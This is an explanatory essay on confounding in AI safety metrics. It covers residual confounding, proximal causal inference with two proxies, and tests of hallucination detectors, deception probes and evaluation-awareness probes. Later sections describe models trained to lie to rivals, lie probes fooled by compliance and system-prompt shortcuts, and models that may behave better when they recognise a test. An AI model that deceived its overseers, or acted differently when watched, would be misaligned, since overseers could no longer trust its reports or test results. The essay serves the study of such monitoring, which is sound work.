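Suppose somebody rates each task as hard or easy and gets 80% of each kind right, regardless of the prompt's length:

| Rating | Prompt | Tasks | Really hard | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Long | 740 | 720 | 289 | 39.05% |
| Hard | Short | 260 | 80 | 41 | 15.77% |
| Easy | Long | 260 | 180 | 76 | 29.23% |
| Easy | Short | 740 | 20 | 44 | 5.95% |

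Half of the tasks have each rating, so the adjusted effect of length is:

½ × (39.05% − 15.77%) + ½ × (29.23% − 5.95%) = 23.3 percentage points

The true effect is zero, but the gap before adjustment was 28 points. Adjusting for the rating removed only about a sixth of that gap.

Adjusting for the difficulty rating removed so little of the bias because a long prompt is evidence that a task is hard. Of the tasks rated easy, 69% of those with long prompts are actually hard, compared with 3% of those with short prompts. So tasks with the same rating can still differ greatly in difficulty. Epidemiologists call the remaining bias residual confounding.

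A more accurate rating helps, but it has to be very accurate:

| Accuracy of the rating | False effect of length after adjustment |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 28.0 points |
| 80% | 23.3 points |
| 90% | 17.1 points |
| 95% | 11.0 points |
| 99% | 2.9 points |
| 100% | 0 points |

Adding more tasks would make the researcher more certain of the adjusted effect, but the estimate would still be wrong. The 95% interval around it would run from about 19 to 27 points with 2,000 tasks, and from 22.9 to 23.7 with 200,000.

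In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 summer days on which ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths rose together only because of the heat. The correlation between the two was 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, they found a false link between ice cream and deaths in 92% of the runs.

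Adjusting for a poor measure is still usually better than not adjusting. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) describes this as the conventional wisdom, which statisticians have proved under certain assumptions. The fall from 28 to 23 points fits this view, but it is a mistake to assume that whatever effect remains is real.

### When a metric seems to add something new

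The same problem affects claims about safety metrics. Suppose a probe meant to detect deception responds only to difficulty. It flags 80% of hard tasks and 20% of easy ones, and its errors are unrelated to those of the difficulty rating. Among the tasks rated hard, the model would fail on 38% of those the probe flags and 22.5% of the others. The probe would seem to detect something beyond difficulty, although it is only a second imperfect measure of difficulty.

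Westfall and Yarkoni show how easily this happens. They consider two measures of the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of its variation is real and the rest is error. If the thing itself has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, researchers studying 300 people will conclude more than 65% of the time that each measure makes its own contribution to predicting the outcome.

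If a probe and a surface feature together predict failure better than either does alone, the probe carries extra information, but that information may be about the same hidden cause that the surface feature measures.

### One rating with a known error rate

A single imperfect rating is enough if researchers know exactly how often it is wrong. Let H be the number of failures on hard tasks with long prompts, and E the number on easy tasks with long prompts. The rating puts 80% of the first group and 20% of the second among the tasks rated hard, so the failures in the table give two equations:

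0.8 × H + 0.2 × E = 289

0.2 × H + 0.8 × E = 76

The solution is H = 360 and E = 5, which are the true numbers. The same calculation shows that 900 of the long prompts belong to hard tasks and 100 to easy ones. The failure rates are therefore 40% for hard tasks and 5% for easy ones, the same as for short prompts, so the effect of length is zero.

Pearl (2012) studies corrections of this kind in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* and calls them "effect restoration". Their results depend heavily on the assumed error rate. If the researcher assumed the rating was 85% accurate instead of 80%, the same calculation would give length a false effect of 14 points. To learn the error rate, researchers need the true difficulty of at least a sample of tasks, and it isn't obvious how to establish that for an AI model.

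A second measure can take the place of this outside knowledge. Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, derived conditions under which researchers can recover an effect with or without an external study of the errors. Their general method for two measures first estimates one measure's error rates from the data. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, showed that researchers can skip this step. With two suitable measures, they can recover the effect even if they can't work out from the data how often either measure is wrong.

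### What the two measures must satisfy

Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020), in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, developed this result into a general framework, now usually called proximal causal inference. Let X be the supposed cause (a long or short prompt), Y the outcome (failure or no failure) and U the hidden cause (difficulty). The framework uses two measures of U, called proxies:

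- Z must not affect the outcome. Once we know a task's difficulty and prompt length, Z tells us nothing more about whether the model fails: Z ⊥ Y | U, X.
- W must not be affected by the supposed cause. Once we know the difficulty, W tells us nothing more about prompt length or about Z: W ⊥ (X, Z) | U.

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". The second condition also rules out shared errors. If Z rates a hard task as easy, W must be no more likely than usual to make the same mistake.

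Z may affect the supposed cause, and W may affect the outcome. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues give an example from HIV treatment. A count of immune cells could serve as Z because doctors use it to decide whom to treat. The count doesn't itself affect the disease; it only reflects the state of the immune system, which does. A test of memory and thinking could serve as W in a study of later mental decline.

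U must also include every important common cause of X and Y, and each level of U must include both long and short prompts.

Finally, the measures must vary enough with the hidden cause, a requirement called completeness. For Z, it says that for every prompt length x and any function g:

E[g(U) | Z, X = x] = 0 for every value of Z only if g(U) = 0

Here E means the average. A function of the hidden cause can average to zero at every value of Z only if the function is itself zero. A similar condition requires W to vary enough with Z.

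If all the variables are categorical, each measure needs at least as many categories as the hidden cause. If difficulty has two levels, yes-or-no ratings can be enough, provided they are correlated with each other among the long prompts and among the short ones. Researchers can check that correlation, but they can't check the independence conditions directly because they don't observe U.

### The bridge function

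A bridge function, h, converts W into a stand-in for the effect of the hidden cause on the outcome. Researchers find it by solving this equation for every combination of Z and X:

E[Y | Z, X] = sum over w of h(w, X) × P(w | Z, X)

The left side is the failure rate for tasks with a given rating Z and prompt length X. The right side is the average of h for the same tasks. Both sides contain only things researchers can observe.

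They then calculate the failure rate that would result if every prompt had length x:

E[Y(x)] = sum over w of h(w, x) × P(w)

The second equation replaces P(w | Z, X) with P(w), the distribution of W over all 2,000 tasks, so long and short prompts get the same mix of difficulty.

Now give the 2,000 tasks a second rating that is also right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to those of the first. Call the first rating Z and the second W, with 1 for hard and 0 for easy:

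| Prompt | Z | Failure rate | Share with W = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1 | 39.05% | 78.38% |
| Long | 0 | 29.23% | 61.54% |
| Short | 1 | 15.77% | 38.46% |
| Short | 0 | 5.95% | 21.62% |

W has only two values, so h is a straight line. For long prompts, its slope is the difference in failure rates divided by the difference in the shares with W = 1:

(0.3905 − 0.2923) ÷ (0.7838 − 0.6154) = 0.583

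The line must also pass through the observed points, which gives:

h(w) = −0.067 + 0.583w

The short prompts give the same function. For example, −0.067 + 0.583 × 0.3846 is 0.158, their failure rate when Z = 1. Half of all tasks have W = 1, so the predicted failure rate for both lengths is:

−0.067 + 0.583 × 0.5 = 0.225

The model would fail on 22.5% of the tasks whether every prompt was long or every prompt was short, so the estimated effect of length is zero, which is correct.

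The average of h at each level of difficulty is the true failure rate, although h itself isn't a failure rate, since it is negative when W = 0. W is 1 for 80% of hard tasks and 20% of easy ones, so h averages −0.067 + 0.583 × 0.8 = 0.40 for hard tasks and −0.067 + 0.583 × 0.2 = 0.05 for easy ones. The method recovers these rates without data on which tasks were hard or how accurate the ratings were.

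The method also detects real effects. If long prompts added 10 points to the failure rate at both levels of difficulty, the function for long prompts would be 0.033 + 0.583w. The predicted rates would be 32.5% for long prompts and 22.5% for short ones, a difference of 10 points.

A second rating is enough only if researchers use it this way. If they instead compared only tasks with the same pair of ratings, length would still have a false effect of about 17 points. With five independent ratings, the false effect would still be about 8 points.

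### Two negative controls as the two measures

The two negative controls from the 2,000-task example can serve as Z and W. Subtracting the stronger second model's gap left 14 points wrongly attributed to length, because difficulty affected the two models differently.

The bridge function avoids this error. Let Z be the length of the hidden description, which the first model never received, and let W be 1 if the second model fails on the short version of the task. The first model fails twice as often as the second on both hard tasks (40% against 20%) and easy ones (5% against 2.5%), so solving the equation, which uses Z to relate the two models' failures, gives h(w) = 2w. The second model fails on 11.25% of all tasks, so the predicted failure rate for the first is again 22.5% at both lengths.

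### Less precision and a medical example

Researchers often use two regressions instead of solving the equation by hand. The first predicts W from Z and X, and the second predicts Y from X and the predicted W. If a linear bridge function is suitable, the coefficient of X in the second regression is the estimated effect of X on Y.

This estimate is much less precise than the one from ordinary adjustment. With 2,000 tasks and the two 80% ratings, its 95% interval would extend about 13 points in either direction, compared with 4 for ordinary adjustment, so a real effect of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take more than 20,000 tasks.

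Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues applied the method to 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter inserted into the right side of the heart. They worried that doctors had chosen this procedure for sicker patients. After ordinary adjustment for the recorded measurements, the procedure seemed to shorten survival during the first 30 days by 1.25 days. When they used four blood measurements as proxies for the patient's underlying condition, the estimate rose to 1.80 days, and its standard error rose from 0.28 to 0.43.

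Nobody knows the true effect, so the comparison can't show which estimate is better. The two measurements used as W, blood acidity and the share of red cells in the blood, are also open to question. Ringlein, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Proximal Causal Inference*, warn that a measurement is less likely to be a valid W if doctors use it to choose a treatment, and doctors in intensive care may well look at blood results before deciding on a procedure.

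### Getting two measures from text

It can be hard to find two suitable measures in existing data. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, propose getting them from written records with language models. Suppose researchers want to compare two drugs, and an unrecorded heart condition affects both the choice of drug and the outcome. Their method has four steps:

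1. Keep only text written before the treatment.
2. Choose two separate texts about each patient, such as a nurse's notes and a report on a heart scan.
3. Have one language model judge from the first text whether the patient has the condition, and a different model judge from the second. Neither model gets any labelled examples.
4. Check how strongly the two judgements agree, and estimate the effect only if they pass.

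Using the same text for both judgements breaks the independence condition. If a nurse forgets to mention an irregular heartbeat, both models are likely to miss it. Their errors then come from the text as well as the hidden cause, and the method can't separate the two.

Text written after the treatment causes a different problem because it may describe the treatment or its results. The judgements would then depend on things the proxies must not depend on.

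Chen and colleagues tested this with made-up data in which the true effect was 1.3:

| Source of the two measures | Estimated effect | Interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Separate texts, one model | 1.304 | 1.35–1.42 |
| Separate texts, two models | 1.343 | 1.82–1.94 |
| Same text, two models | 1.407 | 7.9–8.41 |
| Same text, one model | 1.430 | Effectively infinite |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the judgements agree. It is the odds that W is 1 when Z is 1, divided by the odds that W is 1 when Z is 0. A value of 1 means the judgements are unrelated, so at least one of them probably carries no information about the hidden cause. A very high value suggests that they share errors. Chen and colleagues required the whole interval to lie between 1 and an upper limit, which they set at 2.

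They also used real hospital notes and diagnoses with invented treatments and outcomes, so that they knew the true effect. The judgements came from two open models, FLAN-T5 XXL and OLMo-7B-Instruct. Two of the combinations in the main results passed the check, and both gave estimates with little bias. The combinations that failed often gave biased estimates. In one failed case, a patient's lung cancer had influenced both the nursing notes and the radiology report, although cancer wasn't the hidden cause under study.

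However, an upper limit that is too low will reject good measures. In the 2,000-task example, the two ratings meet every condition perfectly, but their odds ratio is 4.5, so a limit of 2 would reject them. Two ratings with 95% accuracy and independent errors would have an odds ratio of about 91. Chen and colleagues leave the limit to the analyst, who should allow for as much agreement as the hidden cause could produce by itself. That depends on how accurate the measures are, which the analyst normally doesn't know.

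### Could two judge models rate difficulty?

No published study seems to apply proximal causal inference to AI safety metrics. The obvious way to try it would be to have two judge models rate each task's difficulty, but they may well share errors. Many language models learn from similar text, so two of them could both mistake a technical-sounding task for a hard one.

Even a small overlap matters. Suppose the second judge repeats the first judge's rating on some randomly chosen tasks and rates the others independently. Each judge is still right 80% of the time, but length now appears to have an effect:

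| Share of ratings repeated | How often the judges agree | Estimated effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 0 points |
| 10% | 71% | 9 points |
| 25% | 76% | 15 points |
| 50% | 84% | 20 points |
| 100% | 100% | 23 points |

If the judges always agree, the second rating adds nothing, and the method gives the same answer as ordinary adjustment for one rating. The second row is more worrying because the judges agree only three percentage points more often than independent judges would, but this creates a false effect of 9 points.

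The odds-ratio check probably wouldn't catch it. The odds ratio rises from 4.5 to 6.1, but an analyst who thought the judges were 85% accurate would expect about 8.5 from independent ratings.

All the estimates in the table are still closer to the truth than the unadjusted gap of 28 points, but this isn't guaranteed. *Bias formulas for violations of proximal identification assumptions* (Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where a second hidden factor affects both Z and W but not the supposed cause or the outcome. In its linear model, if the supposed cause has the same effect at every level of the hidden cause, the method is still less biased than no adjustment when both hidden factors make Z and W agree. If one factor makes them agree and the other makes them disagree, the bias can be larger than with no adjustment, and it has no upper limit.

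Using different models seems to reduce shared errors. In the hospital notes, Chen and colleagues could compare the judgements with the recorded diagnoses. Among patients with the same diagnosis, independent errors would give an odds ratio of 1. In three combinations of diagnosis and notes, the ratio was between 1.6 and 2.4 with one model for both texts, and between 1.1 and 1.3 with two models. The errors were therefore closer to independent with two models, but still not independent.

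A third rating could help researchers detect shared errors. Kummerfeld, Lim and Shi (2022), in *Data-driven Automated Negative Control Estimation (DANCE)*, developed a test for measures that neither affect nor depend on the supposed cause or the outcome. If three ratings, A, B and C, are related to each other and to prompt length only through one hidden cause, their covariances (how much each pair varies together) should satisfy:

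cov(A, B) × cov(C, X) = cov(A, C) × cov(B, X)

If only A and B share errors, only the left side changes. But if all three judges share errors to the same degree, both sides change equally and the test doesn't detect the errors. One of the three ratings should therefore come from a very different source, such as how long people take to do the task.

### Other conditions that judge models could break

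A judge that reads the original prompt may tend to rate tasks with long prompts as hard. Its rating would then depend on prompt length, the supposed cause, and couldn't serve as W. Researchers could instead show the judge a standard short summary of the task, provided the summary doesn't vary with the original prompt's length. They should also hide the model's answer, because a judge that sees a wrong answer may decide that the task was hard.

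The judge that rates difficulty shouldn't also decide whether the answer failed, because its biases could affect both judgments and link Z to the failure label in a way that difficulty doesn't explain. The method also doesn't correct labels that are biased against long answers, because that bias isn't a common cause of length and failure.

Difficulty may also be too complicated for a yes-or-no rating. Ringlein and colleagues illustrate the problem with a study of antidepressants. The researchers assume one hidden cause, whether a patient's depression resists treatment, and find two yes-or-no measures that seem suitable. A colleague points out that a history of repeated depression is a separate hidden cause. The independence conditions fail if the researchers leave it out of U, but including it gives U four values, and a measure with only two values can't distinguish all four.

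An evaluation could have the same problem if its tasks are both hard and vague. Defining the hidden cause more broadly makes the independence conditions easier to believe but requires richer measures. Ratings on several scales might be enough, though researchers would still have to argue that the scales covered everything important.

### Randomising the feature

For many surface features of prompts, researchers can avoid these problems by assigning the feature at random. They could write a long and a short version of each of the 2,000 tasks and toss a coin to decide which one the model gets. Hard tasks would then be about equally common in both groups, so nobody would need to rate difficulty. The 95% interval would be about ±4 points, compared with ±13 for the proximal method. Giving the model both versions of every task, as in the rewriting experiments, would usually be even more precise.

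Rewriting a prompt can change more than its length. Researchers can look for those other changes by comparing the two versions, but they can't check two judges' errors this way because nobody has observed the quantity being judged.

Proximal methods would be most useful when an experiment is impossible. For example, a developer may want to know whether the language that real users chose contributed to past failures. If the developer has good measures of what those users were asking for, proximal methods could give a better answer than ordinary adjustment.

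Proximal methods can't show whether long answers are a cause or a symptom of failure, because they assume that failure doesn't affect answer length.

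## Does the metric still work when the surface feature is held fixed or reversed?

A surface feature such as answer length is easier to measure than task difficulty, so researchers can test a safety metric on data where the feature no longer helps it. They can compare answers with similar values of the feature. A stricter design matches failures with non-failures that have the same value. The strictest design uses data in which the feature's usual relationship with failure is reversed.

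### What an AUROC of 0.5 means in each design

Suppose a metric's score has three parts:

score = a × failure + b × feature + noise

Failure and feature are each 0 or 1, and the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Let d be the difference between the average scores of failures and non-failures. Then:

AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. In an ordinary test where every failure has the feature and no other answer does, d = a + b. If the feature is identical in both groups, d = a. If only the non-failures have it, d = a − b. Here are four metrics that look equally good on the ordinary test:

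| What the metric responds to | Ordinary test | Feature identical | Feature reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only failure (a = 2, b = 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Both equally (a = 1, b = 1) | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Mostly the feature (a = 0.5, b = 1.5) | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Only the feature (a = 0, b = 2) | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

When the surface feature is the same for every answer, an AUROC near 0.5 means that the metric had relied on the feature, or on something that disappeared with it. Because the feature doesn't vary, an AUROC below 0.5 must mean that something else is making the metric rank answers in the wrong order.

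When the feature is reversed, an AUROC near 0.5 could come from a useless metric or from one that responds equally to failure and to the feature. A value below 0.5 means that the feature, or something that goes with it, affects the score more than failure does. The metric may still contain information about failure, like the one in the third row.

Comparing answers within length bands is a looser form of matching. An AUROC near 0.5 within the bands suggests that the metric mostly separated long answers from short ones. A value below 0.5 means that the metric tends to rank answers of similar length in the wrong order, even if it does well overall. But length still varies a little inside each band, so a metric that relies on length may stay slightly above 0.5.

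### Hallucination detection within length bands

In the example with 2,000 tasks, the safety metric would do equally well in every band of prompt length, because its flags don't depend on length.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* applies this design to a detector that reads an AI agent's internal activations. The detector looks for mistakes in the agent's calls to other software, such as a flight date that the user never gave. The researchers sorted about 300 calls into four equal groups by length and compared the detector with a judge model trained on the same examples:

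| Length in characters | Share with hallucinations | Detector's AUROC | Judge's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 45% | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90–127 | 61% | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128–173 | 58% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174–853 | 70% | 0.955 | 0.903 |

The detector works at every length in the table. On the 31 longest calls, its AUROC was 0.865, with a standard deviation of 0.080, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

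This test was fairly easy to pass, though. Judging by the shares in the table, a predictor that knew only a call's length group would have an AUROC of about 0.59, so a detector that relied on length could not have reached 0.95. Holding length fixed is more informative when length predicts failure nearly as well as the metric does.

*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) gives a similar result for hallucinations in answers to financial questions. The detector missed 19% to 24% of hallucinations in every length quartile, whether the researchers measured the length of the question or of the supporting text. A steady miss rate is reassuring, but the false alarm rate could still vary with length.

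Grouping data into wide bands by a surface feature can leave much of that feature's influence in place. *UMAS* (2026) presents an uncertainty score for groups of language models that work together. Length alone had an average AUROC of 0.663 over 20 settings. Within quarters of the data sorted by length, its average was still 0.560, so it kept more than a third of its advantage over guessing (0.5). The researchers therefore also tested whether adding their score to a prediction based on length improved it. The addition raised the AUROC by 0.056 on average, and the gain was statistically significant in 14 of the 20 settings.

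Matching answers more closely on length removes more of length's predictive power. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matches hallucinated and correct answers by length before testing uncertainty scores. After matching, length alone predicted hallucination little or no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530 in all eight combinations of model and dataset, so a metric that does well on those answers must be using information other than length.

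### When the surface feature is wording

Researchers can't easily sort texts into bands by wording, because a text may contain any of thousands of words. Instead, they can train a word-based predictor to predict the same thing as the metric and measure how well it performs.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tests probes that correct safety classifiers. Each probe reads a classifier's internal activations and estimates whether the classifier's verdict conflicts with the written policy of the company using it. If the probe estimates that the verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items the classifiers missed.

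Predictors trained the same way on words and short character sequences caught 7% to 56%. The probe beat them by at least 21.6 percentage points in all six combinations, and it still beat them in all six when people's labels replaced those of the judge model that applied the policy.

Word counts can match probes at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, but they did much worse here, probably because this task is harder. A safety classifier has already caught the items with obvious warning words, so the ones it misses may contain few such words.

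The probe may catch more errors than the word counter partly because it reverses more verdicts. Both predictors reverse a verdict at the same estimated probability of error, but their false alarm rates were not matched. The information the word counter misses may also still be in the text, since the classifier's activations are computed from that text, and a better text-based predictor might find it.

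### True and false answers under the same system prompt

Lie detectors need stricter tests because researchers often produce lies by instructing a model to lie, which lets a detector infer the label from the instruction. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined this problem with models that played 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*.

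The researchers used an AI system to generate many more questions from a few written by people, and kept 1,486 yes-or-no questions on which a character's beliefs conflict with reality. Three models answered each question twice, once as the character and once as a helpful assistant, giving 8,916 answers. The first author checked all the questions and answers by hand. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an assistant, even if it suited the character.

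A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before a conversation. In the ordinary version of the test, every lie follows a character's system prompt and every true answer follows the assistant's, so a probe could get a perfect score just by detecting which prompt was used. Von Klinski and colleagues removed this cue by placing both the lies and the true answers after the character's prompt.

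They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and a new one of their own. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, including three tests in which a suspected shortcut points the wrong way:

| Probe | Ordinary test | Same system prompt | Likelihood reversed | Belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
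| Factual statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Factual statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| RepE | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Roleplaying | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Instructed-Pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
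| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Roleplaying and Instructed-Pairs are the two Apollo Research probes that Gupta and colleagues tested on sarcasm and acting. RepE uses a similar contrast between honest and untruthful instructions. The last three probes are named after the questions the model is asked.

With the same system prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and the Instructed-Pairs probe's fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The DolusChat probe's score hardly changed. This may be because its training data pairs true and false answers to the same prompt, so the prompt doesn't help the probe tell them apart.

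Both answers had the same system prompt, so the prompt can't explain a value as low as 0.328. But using the same prompt for both reversed two other features. In the ordinary test, the true answer was the more probable one in 83% of pairs. After a flat-earther's prompt, the false answer is more probable, and it is also the answer the prompt asks for.

The inserted text might also have confused the probes, because a model playing a flat-earther would not have written the true answer itself. To check, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the assistant's prompt instead of the character's. The "Did you lie?" probe rose to 0.991 and seven of the nine earlier versions also improved, so inserted text alone doesn't explain the failures.

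### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

Von Klinski and colleagues then built a dataset for each of three suspected shortcuts:

- **Likelihood (200 answers).** The model takes part in a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, and nearly all the earlier answers are wrong. It therefore expects another wrong answer. The false answer was more probable in every pair.
- **Persona belief (200 answers).** The system prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
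- **Compliance (400 answers).** The system prompt demands a number in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the correct answer appears as (13) and the wrong one as [11]. Other examples demand round brackets, so the type of bracket doesn't reveal the truth.

When compliance was reversed, all but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.032 and 0.393. These probes usually rated a wrong answer in the right format as more truthful than a right answer in the wrong format. The researchers suggest that because training teaches models to be honest, lying and breaking instructions may look alike in a model's activations.

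The exception, "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956 with compliance reversed, but it had ranked lies backwards in the ordinary test (0.196). Flipping its scores would give 0.804 in the ordinary test and 0.044 with compliance reversed, much like the others.

This is strong evidence that compliance can outweigh truth in these probes' scores, but weaker evidence that compliance caused the failures under the shared system prompt. DolusChat had the lowest score with compliance reversed but did well under the shared prompt, and so did the chat-format probe trained on factual statements. Following a rule about brackets may be quite different from staying in character inside a model.

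### Why the new probe's perfect scores were expected

The new probe's training data includes simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. It also includes questions for which the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, such as "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers inserted both "Yes" and "No" as answers and labelled each by whether it was correct. For these questions, the models assigned more than 99% of the probability to the false answer they were told to give.

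Truth conflicted with both likelihood and compliance in the training data, so a probe that relied on either would have done badly on that data. The researchers acknowledge that this probe's perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests mainly show that the training worked. Its perfect score with belief reversed doesn't set it apart, because three of the earlier probes also scored 1.000.

The score of 0.976 under the shared system prompt is more informative because the training data contained no characters. But in that test, truth also conflicts with likelihood and compliance, which the probe had learned not to rely on.

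In a step-by-step comparison, much of the gain under the shared prompt came from changing where the probe read the model's activations. The plain-text probe had read them at the last word of each statement. Moving it to the marker that ends an answer raised its AUROC under the shared prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. Changing to a chat format made little difference there. Adding the questions with conflicting instructions raised the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.976, and from 0.105 to 1.000 with compliance reversed.

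### A probe that passed the reversed tests and still failed

On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 in the ordinary test, with likelihood reversed and with belief reversed, and 0.990 with compliance reversed. Under the shared system prompt, it scored 0.171.

Von Klinski and colleagues' probe passed all the known tests, but it could still rely on an unknown shortcut. They say that further confounders probably remain and could make their probe fail too. It already does worse with some fictional characters. On Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC under the shared prompt was 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books, compared with an average of 0.900.

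Nobody has identified what caused the "Did you lie?" probe's errors. The method asks the model whether it has just lied and reads its activations at the reply. One possible cause is that a model still playing a flat-earther treats the statement that the Earth is round as the lie. The test with Nora wouldn't reveal this, because its prompt leaves the model free to disagree with her.

A defender could also object to the labels, since an actor who speaks a character's lines isn't lying. Gupta and colleagues took this view and counted it as an error when a probe flagged a medieval peasant's answers. Von Klinski and colleagues counted it as an error when a probe failed to flag a medieval physician's false answers. A probe can't satisfy both standards. The first suits a developer who wants to know whether a model is scheming, and the second suits one who wants to keep false medical advice from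 users, whatever role the model is playing.

### What a backwards ranking reveals about the model

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a flaw in a truth probe's training data can make the probe score below 0.5 on a deceptive model. Such a score is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

In his experiment, a model learns a secret number, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true number and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained only on those conversations could learn either one, and its training data can't show which. With a rival, the two are opposites, so:

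AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained to detect the truth in conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be decoded from them.

The second probe had about twice as much training data, including labelled lies, which a developer may not have. The prompt also stated the secret number, so the probe may have detected a stored copy of it rather than anything resembling a belief. The experiment does show that the score can be near zero even when the model's activations contain the truth.

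Results on MASK, a less artificial test of whether models stay honest under pressure to lie, support the same conclusion. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a standard deception probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on questions from MASK. When they trained the probe with instructions about dishonesty under pressure, its AUROC rose to 0.697. They chose those instructions after seeing the results, so 0.697 is optimistic. But across 2,000 probes, the choice of honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer of the model that the probe read explained 2.7%.

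### Can models tell a test from real use?

Format causes a similar problem in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. If models behave better when they recognise one, safety tests will make them look safer than they are. But test questions often look like exams and real requests often look like chat, so a probe could seem to detect testing when it only detects multiple-choice questions.

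In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's purpose from its format by collecting test questions and real user requests in both exam and chat formats. A language model rewrote some of the real requests as exam questions. In the main training data, the test questions and the chat requests had matching lengths.

A probe trained in the usual way, on exam-style tests and chat-style requests, misclassified 94.5% of the requests rewritten in exam format and all the tests written in chat format. Giving the requests a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe seems to have responded to the exam layout. When the training data included tests and requests in both formats, the probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and none of the chat-style tests.

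All the chat-style tests came from one collection of dialogues and were shorter than the other prompts, while all the real requests came from another source. The second probe may therefore have succeeded partly by learning to recognise the sources. Tests from a new source would help show whether it did.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses Devbunova's prompts to study what models say when asked whether they are looking at a test. On ordinary chat transcripts, the best of 37 models had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's prompts, the best model reached 0.622. Some of the stronger models fell to about 0.5, including Gemma-2-9B (from 0.676 to 0.508) and Llama-3.1-8B (from 0.644 to 0.491). These two recognised more than 90% of the exam-style tests, but they also misclassified nearly all the exam-style requests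 as tests.

Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on model activations from one set of prompts and tested it on rewritten versions of other prompts. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8% on the rewritten prompts, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. The researchers conclude that the model has an internal signal that doesn't depend on format.

But the rewriting changed both kinds of prompt in the same way, so any difference in wording between them could have remained. Devbunova's prompts are a better test because they vary format and purpose separately. On these prompts, probes on ten Gemma models had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75 at each model's best layer. Picking the best of dozens of layers inflates a probe's score, and the averages over all layers were only 0.46 to 0.60. An internal signal independent of format probably exists, but it is much weaker than 0.98 suggests.

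### When holding a feature fixed removes real signal

A good metric can also fail these tests. If length is part of how failures arise, comparing only answers of equal length removes some of what the metric should detect, a problem statisticians call over-control.

In the earlier example, every sentence has a 10% chance of being unsupported, so 27% of three-sentence answers and 85% of 18-sentence answers fail. The best possible metric would give each answer its exact chance of failure. Its AUROC would be 0.79 on an equal mix of the two lengths, but 0.50 among answers of the same length, because they would all get the same score. Simply counting sentences would give the same AUROCs, and no metric could predict these failures better.

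Agnimo and colleagues found a real case that looks much like this. Length had an AUROC of 0.75 across all of Llama-2-13B's answers. When the answers were sorted by length and split into fifths, the average AUROC within the fifths was only 0.54 to 0.57. Someone who saw only the second result could conclude that length hardly matters.

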